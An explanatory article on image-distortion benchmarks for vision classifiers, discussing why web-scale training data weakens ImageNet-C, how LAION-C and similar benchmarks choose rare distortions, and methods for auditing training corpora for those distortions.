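# Designing image distortions that web-scale vision models have not seen

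## Distortion benchmarks and what web-scale training data changed

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "teapot". Developers usually train it on one set of labelled pictures and test it on others from the same source. Such a test misses many conditions that can cause errors later, such as poor light, camera shake or frost on the lens. Distortion benchmarks test for some of these problems. Their designers take ordinary test pictures, apply an algorithm that adds noise, blur or a more unusual distortion without changing the correct label, and count how many pictures the classifier still labels correctly.

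The best-known benchmark of this kind, ImageNet-C, dates from 2019 and uses distortions that occur in everyday photographs. Classifiers of that time had mostly learned from about a million fairly clean pictures, so noisy or foggy ones were new to them. Many current models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures, in which noise and fog are common. Some designers have therefore started to build distortions that no camera or weather would produce. However, a distortion strange enough to be new may no longer test whether a model can recognise objects.

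### When a picture is out-of-distribution

Take a sharp photograph of a dog on a lawn, and a copy of it covered in heavy grain. Write X for the image and Y for its label. The statistics of a labelled collection then come in two parts: P(X), which is how often each sort of image turns up, and P(Y|X), which is how likely each label is given the image. If the test pictures follow different statistics from the training pictures, there is a distribution shift. Covariate shift is the case where P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the training set held only sharp photographs and the test set holds only grainy ones. Grainy images have become far more common, but a grainy dog is still a dog. (Had someone relabelled all the huskies as wolves between training and testing, P(Y|X) would have changed, which is a different problem.)

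The definition is a little idealised. With enough grain, nobody can see the dog any more, but the benchmark still labels the picture "dog". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a vision model's internal representations, uses ImageNet-C pictures but leaves out the strongest level of distortion because it often hides the object.

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model when it is unlike the model's training data in some stated respect. This is a matter of degree and always depends on the training set. For a model trained on grainy security footage, a sharp photograph of a dog would be more unusual than a grainy one.

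In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP on MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits which simple programs can learn to read very well. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned web pictures but had never trained on MNIST. It got 88% of the digits right, fewer than logistic regression on the raw pixels. When the researchers searched CLIP's training data, they found almost nothing that looked like an MNIST digit. They concluded that it is naive to hope a large enough training set will make all data in-distribution.

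Whether a test set is out-of-distribution (OOD) can also depend on the training set. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for near-duplicates of test images in ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs, and in LAION-400M, an open set of roughly 400 million captioned web images. In a test set of sketches of ImageNet's object classes, about 3.1% of the images had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The pattern was reversed for ImageNet's validation photographs, with 0.14% having a near-duplicate in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set. The sketches are therefore a fair OOD test for a model trained on ImageNet, but a much weaker one for a model trained on LAION-400M.

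### How ImageNet-C works

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which was built by applying 15 types of distortion to ImageNet's validation images. The paper calls these distortions "corruptions" and groups them into four families.

| Family | Distortions | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
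| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | bad focus, textured windows, moving cameras |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting, local stretching, upsampling, compression |

Each of the 15 types comes at five intensity levels, which gives 75 versions of every picture. Where possible, the distortion also varies within a level, so that no two pictures get the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich added four extra types for tuning methods without using the test distortions, which is why some later papers count 19.

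Distortion benchmarks were designed to measure average-case performance. If f is the classifier and c is a distortion drawn from a set C, this is the probability that f(c(x)) equals the correct label y, averaged over images x and distortions c, both weighted by roughly how often they occur in the world. Research on adversarial examples studies the worst case, in which someone searches for a small change that will fool a particular classifier.

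Turning 75 error rates into one score takes two steps. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the share of pictures that classifier f gets wrong under distortion c at level s. Some distortions are simply harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network, and then averaged:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

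CE is the corruption error for one distortion, and mCE is the mean corruption error. Lower is better, and 100% means "as bad as AlexNet". As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model's errors on fog at the five levels are 20, 25, 35, 50 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 55, 70, 85, 93 and 97%. The model's errors add up to 200 and AlexNet's to 400, so the model's CE for fog is 200/400, or 50%.

The 15 corruption errors of ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass. Their mean is 76.9%, which differs from the published mCE of 76.7% because the individual values are rounded.

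Much of that improvement over AlexNet reflects ResNet-50's better accuracy on clean images (23.9% error against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on this measure, meaning that its error rises slightly more under distortion than AlexNet's does, on average. They concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks.

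The AlexNet weighting is a convention, and Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would do. But with this weighting, a given amount of error raises the mCE more on distortions that AlexNet handled fairly well, such as brightness, than on those where it mostly failed. Partly for this reason, it helps to have the plain average error too, which *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports next to the mCE.

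### Why the test was sound, and what web data did to it

ImageNet-C rests on the reasoning that if a model recognises distorted pictures without having seen those distortions in training, it must have learned something about objects that carries over to new conditions. It was reasonable to assume that a network had not seen the distortions if it was trained on ImageNet alone, because most of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images are decent photographs, though some are surely a bit blurred. To protect this assumption, Hendrycks and Dietterich told researchers not to train on the benchmark's distortions, and to declare it if they did.

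The same protocol, however, allowed training on ImageNet plus "whatever other training sets the investigator wishes to include", a loophole that looked harmless in 2019.

OpenAI then trained CLIP to match pictures with captions. In each training step, the model receives a batch of N pictures with their captions and turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the model so that the N true pairs become similar and the N² − N false pairs become dissimilar. The trained model can then classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each candidate class and picking the closest. CLIP needs no hand-labelled examples for this, so its training set can be as large as the supply of captioned pictures on the web.

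OpenAI released CLIP but kept its training data private, so LAION, a non-profit research organisation, set out to build an open substitute. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest version, which has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. The team started with about 50 billion images from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removed pictures with very short captions, very small files, and anything malicious, oversized or redundant. The last filter, which used CLIP itself to check that each caption matched its picture, removed about 90% of the candidates. None of these steps screens for blur, noise or compression damage. A photograph of a dog in fog, captioned "dog in fog", would have a good chance of getting through. If anything, the CLIP filter tends to remove pictures too damaged for CLIP to match to their captions.

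LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford found links to suspected child abuse material in it, and published a cleaned version of 5.5 billion pairs in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). The new version is a subset of the old one, and its images come from web data up to September 2022, so the withdrawal changes little about which distortions are likely to appear in a LAION-trained model's training data.

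ImageNet-C rests on the premise that its distortions are new to the model, which fails for models trained on web-scale data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models have probably seen every realistic distortion already, and it shows LAION images that resemble ImageNet-C's. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted ImageNet-C's distortions to be both new to the model and common in natural images. That is possible only when the training set is narrow, because distortions that are common in the world are also common in a large sample of the web.

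A high score on ImageNet-C may mean that the model generalises, or that it was exposed to the same or similar distortions during training. This exposure can come from the training pictures themselves or from augmentation, the random changes that developers make to training pictures to get more out of them. It can also come from the training task, since some models learn by filling in hidden parts of images and so train extensively on partly covered objects. The original CLIP used only a random crop as augmentation, so any ability it has to handle blur presumably came from blurred pictures in its training set.

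The most direct way to measure how much of a model's good performance comes from exposure to similar images is to remove those images and retrain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for sketches. They removed the 8.3 million training images, out of about 201 million, that were closer to some test sketch than any ImageNet image was, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would get only about 14%, so close matches in the training data explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

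But many other drawings were still in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a follow-up, uses a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions such as drawings. CLIP trained on 57 million natural photographs alone did significantly worse on renditions. The two experiments suggest that a model can recognize a sketch of a dog without having seen that sketch or one much like it, but that having seen other sketches helps a lot. If noise and blur work the same way, which neither experiment tested, then a model that has seen fog over mountains and motorways will find it easier to recognize a dog in fog, and checking for near-copies of the test images would not detect that earlier exposure.

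Besides exposure, model size and data selection may also explain why some models are more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, using six groups of altered images, including ImageNet-C. It measured how often an alteration turned a right answer into a wrong one. Ten times more training data was associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in that rate, and a model ten times larger with a drop of about 13.4. Bigger models also tended to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so the exact split between the two effects is uncertain. Still, some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more, which suggests that the volume of web data alone doesn't explain robustness.

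Training on noisy pictures does not make a model immune to noise. In *SwordBench*, CLIP's accuracy drops visibly from level 3 for Gaussian noise and from level 4 for shot noise, although these were the only two of the 19 distortions that caused consistent drops across several versions of the model. ImageNet-C can still expose weaknesses in a web-trained model, but passing it no longer shows that the model has coped with something new.

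### Two requirements for a new distortion

LAION-C is the most explicit attempt to create distortions that are out-of-distribution even for models trained on LAION. It applies six artificial distortions, each at five intensity levels, to ImageNet pictures from 16 broad classes.

Li and colleagues required each distortion to be rare even in a web-scale dataset. It also had to test feature extraction that matters for recognising objects, meaning the model's ability to recover from the pixels the shapes, textures and arrangements that distinguish a dog from a chair. The first requirement more or less reverses the rule of 2019, when being common was a reason to include a distortion. The second excludes distortions that are rare only because they destroy the image's content. Scrambling all the pixels of a photograph, for example, would make it unlike almost anything in LAION but would leave nothing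 to recognise.

Making an image rarer can also hide the object in it. Stickers, one of the six distortions, pastes small square pieces of other photographs at random over the picture. A few stickers would not be very novel, since the web presumably has plenty of collages and decal-covered laptops. Making the image really rare takes many more, and each one hides more of the object. Li and colleagues estimate that the stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest level and about 92% at the highest.

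At the top level, the picture is very probably new to the model, but hardly any of the dog is left to extract features from. Some models still give the right answer. Li and colleagues suspect that they use the visible bits of background, much as one might guess "boat" from a strip of open water. If so, they answer correctly without recognising the object. With fewer stickers, more of the object is visible, but the picture also looks more like those already on the web.

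## Checking which distortions the training data already contain

LAION-C's first requirement is that a distortion be rare even in a web-scale dataset. Checking this by eye is impractical because LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, has 2.32 billion images, and a person who looked at one every second without sleeping would need more than seventy years. Auditors therefore rely mostly on programs that search the captions, compare the images with examples, or sort them with a trained classifier.

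### Searching the captions

The easiest audit is to search only the captions for words that describe a distortion, such as "blurry" or "foggy". The search returns a count and a list of all images whose captions contain them.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) built a search of this kind for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects. Their program reduces the words in each caption to their dictionary forms and lists the captions that contain each word. For a two-word concept, it keeps the captions that appear on both lists. This method is fast but crude, because a search for "frosted glass" would also return a caption about a frosted cake next to a glass of milk.

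The number of captions that name a distortion is a poor estimate of how many images have it. Some captions contain the word although the image lacks the distortion. "Noise", for example, presumably appears in many headphone advertisements. A much larger error probably comes from distorted images whose captions don't mention the distortion. LAION's captions are alt-texts, the short descriptions that website owners attach to images. Someone selling a sofa online with a badly focused photo writes "grey sofa, good condition" and doesn't mention the focus. The number of captions containing "blurry" is therefore closer to the number of images whose blur someone thought worth mentioning than to the number of blurry images.

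LAION used CLIP to filter out pairs whose captions don't match their images, but this doesn't fully solve the first problem. *Sieve* (2024), a method for cleaning image-text datasets, shows that CLIP gives fairly high scores to some pairs whose alt-text names things that are not in the picture, because CLIP was trained on similarly noisy pairs. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues measured the mismatch by running an image-tagging model over the pictures and comparing its tags with the captions. In LAION-400M, about 22 million pairs (5.3%) had no concept in common. In YFCC-15M, a smaller set of user-captioned photographs, the share was 36%. Even this check would pass the blurry sofa, since the picture shows a sofa and the caption mentions one.

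Udandarao, Burg and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models*, looked specifically at how images appear, as opposed to what they show. They defined 27 "data-types", which include Gaussian noise, defocus blur, JPEG compression and rotation, but also cartoons and tattoos. For each one they retrieved every LAION-2B image with a matching keyword in its caption, then looked at 100 of these at random and noted how many really had the property. Multiplying the two gives what they call an abundancy score:

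$$\text{abundancy} = \text{frequency of the keywords} \times \text{share of checked images that fit}$$

In an invented example, if 400,000 captions mention blur and 60 of the 100 images checked are blurred, the estimate is 240,000 blurred images. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the plausible range is 200,000 to 280,000. This correction removes false hits but still leaves out blurred images whose captions don't mention blur. If only one blurred image in fifty has a caption that mentions it, the true number is about 12 million.

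The same researchers asked 39 vision-language models to pick the right description of the data-type for pictures of animals. They scored the models by informedness, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best CLIP-like models reached about 0.5, whereas the models averaged 0.89 at naming the animal. The models did worst on simple changes such as noise and rotation. Data-types with a higher abundancy score tended to be easier for the models, with a rank correlation of 0.56 on synthetic pictures and 0.49 on natural ones. The researchers attribute the weak results partly to a shortage of suitable training examples.

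Noise could be common in web data even though its abundancy score is low, because the score counts only pictures whose captions mention the noise. A model needs such captions to learn what noise is called, but it may only need noisy pictures captioned "dog" to learn to recognise a dog through noise. The dataset could contain millions of those pictures without the score counting them.

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and for related concepts as part of their case against the benchmark. They easily found images that resemble all four families: noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They call this a qualitative assessment, and they give examples without frequencies. The examples are enough to refute the assumption that a web-trained model was not trained on anything like ImageNet-C, but they don't show whether fog is ten or ten thousand times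 as common as impulse noise, or whether LAION has many images as badly damaged as those at level 5. The examples are also arranged by family, and the 15 distortions are probably not equally common. JPEG artefacts must be nearly everywhere on the web, while photographs taken through frosted glass are presumably rare.

### Searching by image similarity

Another way is to start from pictures. A neural network turns every image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and two images count as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. For a test image t and a training set D, the auditor computes

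$$s(t)=\max_{x\in D}\ \cos\big(e(t),e(x)\big)$$

where e is the embedding and the cosine runs from −1 to 1. What comes out is the closest training image for each test image, with a number that says how close it is. The method doesn't depend on captions, so it could in principle find blur that nobody mentioned.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used CLIP embeddings in this way and found that CLIP classified sketches more accurately when the training data contained a closer match. It correctly classified about 35% of the sketches whose closest match had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate.

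However, the method has a weakness when used to find distortions. When Udandarao, Burg and colleagues plotted CLIP's embeddings of their animal pictures, the animals formed distinct clusters, while most data-types were mixed together. A search with a picture of a dog in fog would therefore probably return dogs, whether or not they were in fog. A network is worse at finding foggy pictures the less fog changes its embeddings, so an auditor would do better with a network that keeps information about image quality.

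Three of the 27 data-types did form tight clusters: tattoos, images with writing over them, and images cut into patches and reshuffled. CLIP's embeddings no longer separated the animals well in these three. Embedding search may work better for more destructive distortions, which would include several in LAION-C, than for ordinary blur.

### Sorting the corpus with a classifier

The third approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples and run it over the corpus or a sample of it. The classifier returns a label and a confidence for each image, which the auditor can use to estimate what share of the corpus has a given property.

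Mayilvahanan and colleagues considered this in 2023 but decided against it because they didn't see how to draw the boundary. For example, it was unclear whether a search for sketches should include a tattoo, or a small drawing on a mug in an ordinary photograph. In the follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, the team added a third category for such cases. Annotators sorted images into natural pictures, renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures) and ambiguous ones. They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and 12,000 from existing test sets. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels and kept the rest for validation and testing.

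The estimated share of renditions depends heavily on how strict the classifier's thresholds are. With thresholds set for 98% precision on the validation set, the classifier labels 7.9% of LAION-200M as renditions, or about 16 million images, but it misses about two thirds of the renditions in the validation set. With the default thresholds, it labels 13.9% as renditions, or about 28 million images, but around a quarter of these labels are wrong. For ImageNet's training set, the corresponding shares are 0.4% and 1.2%.

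An auditor can easily make labelled examples of a distortion, for instance by using an algorithm to blur clean pictures. A classifier trained on these examples may still miss the blur that real cameras produce. Blur also varies in degree, so the auditor has to decide how blurry a picture must be to count as blurred.

Classifier errors are a bigger problem for rare distortions. Suppose one image in a million is a photo mosaic, and a classifier recognises every mosaic but also wrongly flags one in a thousand other images. In 200 million images, it will flag all 200 mosaics and about 200,000 other images. A classifier accurate enough to measure the share of drawings can therefore be almost useless for something that rare, unless people check the images it flags.

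### Removing the images and retraining

Finding similar images in the training data doesn't show that they affected the model, so Mayilvahanan's group tested this by removing them and retraining CLIP.

The 2023 study did this for more than sketches. The researchers started with LAION-200M plus ImageNet's training images and removed every image closer to a test image than any ImageNet image was. They did this separately for six test sets, and once for all six together, and trained a new CLIP model each time.

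| Test set | Images removed for it (millions) | Accuracy before | After removal for this set | After removal for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 0.38 | 68.7% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs) | 0.27 | 59.7% | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-A (images chosen because a ResNet-50 failed on them) | 0.14 | 23.3% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| ObjectNet (odd viewpoints and positions) | 0.27 | 44.0% | 43.7% | 44.4% |
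| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 5.74 | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.34 | 50.2% | 44.8% | 44.1% |

Removing images for all six test sets eliminated 12.4 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy fell by five or six points on renditions and sketches and by little more than one point on the other sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues attributed most of CLIP's advantage to other properties of the data, such as its size and diversity.

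However, when the group later ran its classifier over the set left after the removal for all six, it found that at least 6.4% of the images, more than ten million, were still renditions.

In the second study, the researchers removed the whole category. They used the strict classifier to select 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition), then trained CLIP on different mixtures of the two. The next table gives average accuracies on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong kind. All four training sets are the same size, about 57 million images each.

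| Training set | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million of them replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions are less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on a random sample, but slightly more accurate on natural images. LAION-Natural also lacks ambiguous images, so comparing only the first and last rows would not show which missing images caused the drop. In the mixtures, putting renditions back restores the lost accuracy, which suggests that the missing renditions were responsible. The gap stayed about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so it is less likely to vanish at a larger scale.

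The two papers' measurements are consistent, although *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* says that its findings directly challenge the 2023 study, whose five authors worked on both papers. The disagreement is about whether to call CLIP's success with unseen sketches generalisation, which depends on whether an unseen sketch in a familiar style counts as new. The 17.8% result is still much better than guessing, so a model trained only on natural images does learn something about drawings.

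Neither study gives direct evidence about distortions. The annotators judged images by texture and still counted a photograph with a minor filter as natural. LAION-Natural may therefore contain many grainy, foggy and heavily compressed photographs, so ImageNet-C is no better a test of unseen distortions for a model trained on it than for one trained on LAION. Noise also differs from a style in that it leaves most contours in place, so a model trained on clean photographs might cope with noise more easily than with drawings. To find out, someone would have to sort the corpus by noise or blur, remove everything above some threshold, and retrain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* says its method should work for other shifts if a small labelled set can be made, but that some shifts will be hard to define.

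If distortions do behave like styles, an auditor of LAION-C should look for broad families of distortions. Even if LAION has no picture of a boat covered in square patches of other photographs, a model might get help with Stickers from many pictures in which other objects cover the main one, or from a training task that hides parts of images.

### How rare is rare enough

A distortion can make up a tiny fraction of a web-scale dataset and still appear many times. If it affects one image in a million, it appears about once in ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, 400 times in LAION-400M, and 2,000 times in a set of two billion. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so a model trained on two billion images may have trained on more examples of the distortion than an ImageNet model has of goldfish.

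Sampling is also a hard way to show that something is this rare. If an auditor finds no mosaics in n random images, the true share is, with 95% confidence, below roughly 3/n. For the 19,000 labelled LAION images, that limit would be about 1 in 6,300, which still allows more than 300,000 mosaics in two billion images. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would have to check three million images.

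Whether 2,000 examples would help a model much is a separate question. The best evidence comes from the concept-frequency study, in which Udandarao and colleagues compared how often each of their 4,029 concepts occurs in a training set with how well models do on it. They used ten CLIP models and 24 image generators, and five training sets with 3 to 400 million images. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency:

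$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of examples})$$

Each gain of b points thus requires ten times as many examples. The trend held after the researchers removed the 50 million LAION-200M images most similar to the test sets, and also for models trained only on synthetic images.

One can read this relation as good news for LAION-C, since models do poorly on rare things. Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 CLIP models on images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, and found that the models scored up to 20 points lower on them than on ImageNet. Models would similarly do worse on a distortion with 2,000 examples than on one with 20 million.

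But a logarithm also rises fastest at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that b is ten points. Going from 20 examples to 2,000 then adds 20 points, and going from 2,000 to 200,000 adds another 20 but takes a hundred times as many additional pictures. If a distortion behaves like a concept, the first few thousand examples are by far the most valuable, and making the distortion ten times rarer lowers the model's score by only ten points. Under this relation, examples matter at every frequency above zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

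A distortion may not behave like a concept. The study counted images in which both the picture and the caption contained an object such as a goldfish, because the task was to name or depict that object. A model tested on foggy images does not have to name the fog, and what it learns from a car in fog may help it with a dog in fog. If examples add up across objects in this way, 2,000 pictures could help more than the trend for concepts suggests. Two other findings support this possibility. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* found that a model with more natural images in its training set needs far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, and experiments with augmentation suggest that a tiny share of similar training images can be enough.

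### Mosaics, glitch art and collages

Some of LAION-C's distortions look like things that people make and put on the web. Mosaic replaces each small tile of a picture with another picture of similar colour, as in a photo mosaic. Glitched shifts segments of the image sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines. Li and colleagues describe this distortion as artistic, and *LAION-C* cites a free program from 2020 for making such images. Stickers somewhat resembles a collage, and the annotators of LAION-200M were familiar enough with collages to name them in their labelling scheme as an example of an ambiguous image.

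*LAION-C* requires its distortions to have a low probability of occurring even in web-scale data, and it also describes them as distortions that models have not encountered during training. That description is doubtful, at least for Mosaic and Glitched, because photo mosaics and glitch art already exist. The distortions may well meet the low-probability requirement, since even 100,000 photo mosaics would be only one in 20,000 images in a two-billion-image set. By the arithmetic above, though, a low probability doesn't rule out a useful number of examples.

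Li and colleagues can fairly reply that their glitch effect is more intense than earlier versions, and that few web images probably look like the top levels of LAION-C. Captions also matter. Someone who posts a collage probably captions it "summer holiday collage" rather than "boat", so the model gets little training in naming a boat that is nine-tenths covered. This argument is weaker for photo mosaics, which usually have a recognisable subject that the caption is likely to name. Training on such images and captions is roughly what a model would need for Mosaic.

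A caption search could also help to answer this question. People rarely mention accidental blur, but someone who has made a photo mosaic will often say so. An auditor could search the LAION captions for "photo mosaic", "glitch art" and "collage", look at 100 results for each, and estimate a frequency as Udandarao, Burg and colleagues did for their data-types. The estimate would probably still be too low, but by much less than for blur. The LAION-C paper's main evidence that its six distortions are novel is instead how badly models do on them and how far the distorted images' features lie from LAION's.

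### When the training data are secret

All these methods require access to the training data. LAION is open, so anyone can repeat or extend an audit of it. The training data for the original CLIP has not been published, nor has that for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which *LAION-C* also tests. Only the developers of such models can search the data, as Radford and colleagues did when they looked for handwritten digits in CLIP's training set. Developers could publish counts and similarity scores without releasing any images.

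Outsiders can reasonably use an open dataset as a stand-in for private training data, because web datasets resemble one another. Udandarao and colleagues compared how often the concepts they studied appear in four open datasets of different sizes and with different selection rules. The correlations between datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, and the lowest three all involved LAION-400M. Models trained on private data, including OpenAI's CLIP, did clearly worse on concepts that are rare in the open datasets, which suggests that these concepts are rare in the private datasets too.

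The stand-in is less reliable for distortions because the correlations concern objects. A developer who filters for sharp, attractive pictures could remove most of the blurred ones without much changing the mix of objects. Augmentation also adds distortions that a search of the original images would not find. LAION-5B dates from 2022, so it cannot contain the LAION-C test images, which were published in 2025. Later training sets could contain them, although Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on the benchmark.

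An auditor can also try to infer a model's training data from its behaviour, by testing whether it fails on exactly the distortions that are rare in LAION. This works tolerably well for objects, since there is no obvious reason why a wormsnake should be much harder to recognise than a common snake. But distortions are often rare because they are extreme, and extreme distortions are hard for any model, so failure doesn't show that the model hasn't seen them. Asking the model to name the distortion doesn't help much either, since CLIP-like models recognise animals in pictures whose noise they cannot name. If the training data are secret, an outside auditor can therefore establish only that a distortion is rare in LAION, and has to assume that it is also rare in the model's training data.

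## Designing distortions to test particular visual abilities

A LAION-C distortion has to be rare and also test feature extraction. Li and colleagues tried to meet the second requirement by tying each distortion to a visual ability, such as recognising a partly hidden object. They drew on older laboratory experiments and on attacks designed to fool classifiers.

### Earlier artificial distortions

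Researchers were comparing human and machine vision on very artificial images years before LAION existed. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) tested people and networks on eidolons, pictures whose local structure a program has scrambled. People recognised the objects considerably better than the networks did, though they had almost certainly had little practice with such pictures. The paper concludes that networks need representations that carry over to new distortions, because there are unlimited possible distortions.

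*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks on twelve kinds of distortion, using about 83,000 human trials. People did better on nearly all twelve. Training a network on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make it robust to uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. Training on uniform noise didn't help with salt-and-pepper noise either. So a distortion may not have to be very strange to be new to a network. However, these networks were trained on far fewer pictures than CLIP, and a model trained on many kinds of distortion may transfer more from one to another.

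Robert Geirhos is also an author of LAION-C, which takes the idea of a 16-class task from the 2018 experiments.

Two of LAION-C's distortions, Glitched and Geometric Shapes, have closer precedents, which Li and colleagues cite. Both are in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019). Its Glitch attack greys out an image, splits it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels separately within each bar. Its Kaleidoscope attack lays randomly coloured polygons over the image. The paper is dated 2019, but both attacks come from a later revision, which tests models released in 2023. The original text, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), introduced only four new attacks: JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor (a patterned noise).

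Kaufmann and colleagues optimise their distortions against the model under test. For Kaleidoscope, their program places the polygons, then repeatedly uses the network's internals to find and make small colour changes that would increase the network's error, within a fixed limit. At the benchmark's medium strength, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.1% to 0.4% for Glitch and 0.0% for Kaleidoscope. Without optimisation, the distortions reduce accuracy only moderately, about as much as ImageNet-C's do.

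LAION-C's distortions are not optimised against any model, so every model gets the same pictures and researchers can compare the answers of models and people image by image. But a random glitch has to be much harsher than an optimised one to cause the same number of errors.

### Choosing from a pool of candidates

Li and colleagues started with candidate distortions aimed at different aspects of vision, including texture, colour and edges. When they tested current models on these, the models did well on the simpler distortions but differed a lot from one another on the more complex ones. They then chose distortions that were hard enough for the models and varied in difficulty for people. They don't list the candidates they discarded or say how many there were.

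Keeping only the distortions that models fail on makes a benchmark better at telling models apart, since a distortion that every model handles doesn't show which is more robust. But it also discards evidence. Suppose a designer invents twenty distortions that are all new to a model, and the model copes with fourteen. Those successes are good evidence that the model generalises, but a benchmark built only from the other six leaves them out. Anyone who reads its average score as a measure of how models handle unfamiliar images in general will be too pessimistic.

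The selection also weakens one of the arguments for LAION-C's novelty. Li and colleagues treat models' lower scores on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C as a sign that LAION-C is further from the training data. But they picked the distortions partly because models did poorly on them, so low scores were to be expected whether or not the distortions were new.

A benchmark that published the results for its rejected candidates shows how large such a selection effect can be. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) introduced the benchmark, OCR-Robust, in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* It tests whether models can read and reason about text in damaged images. They tried 18 distortions on six models at four strengths, using 100 questions. To make the strengths comparable, they adjusted each distortion until a standard measure of perceptual difference gave the same distance from the clean image.

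Let r be the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps under a given distortion. The researchers computed two averages for each distortion c, over models m and strengths s:

$$\text{impact}(c)=\operatorname{mean}_{m,s}\,(1-r_{m,c,s})\qquad\qquad \text{separability}(c)=\operatorname{mean}_{s,\;i<j}\,|r_{i,c,s}-r_{j,c,s}|$$

Impact is the average relative loss of accuracy across models, and separability is the average gap in that loss between pairs of models. If one model keeps 90% of its accuracy and another keeps 60%, the impact is 0.25 and the separability is 0.30. Monotonicity is the share of steps from one distortion strength to the next at which accuracy did not rise.

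Pixelation had the highest impact (0.461) and the second-highest separability (0.295), but Cheng and colleagues dropped it because it made the letters unreadable at moderate strength. From the rest they chose glass blur, motion blur, elastic deformation, colour shift and snow. The average impact, meaning the share of their accuracy that models lost in the pilot, was 0.18 for all 18 candidates and 0.30 for the chosen five.

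The choice also didn't depend only on the formulas. Colour shift had one of the lowest separabilities (0.112) but was included because nothing else in the set tested colour. When the researchers repeated the selection on 1,000 random resamples of the pilot data, colour shift made the final five only 44.2% of the time, and they say that other sets might be as good. Yet in the full benchmark of 812 questions, colour shift was one of the main reasons models did worse on charts and tables than on documents. At the highest strength, several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy on charts and tables. A pilot on 100 questions is an unreliable guide to which distortions will be informative on other pictures, and the same is presumably true of LAION-C's initial tests.

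### The photographs

LAION-C applies all its distortions to the same photographs. Li and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 16 superclasses: ball, bird, boat, bottle, butterfly, car and truck, cat, chair, dog, fish, fruit, instrument, primate, snake, timekeeping and tool. The paper's main text mentions 285 source classes, but its data sheet mentions 200. Some superclasses are broad; in the instructions for GPT-4o and Gemini, "cat" includes lions and "fish" includes whales.

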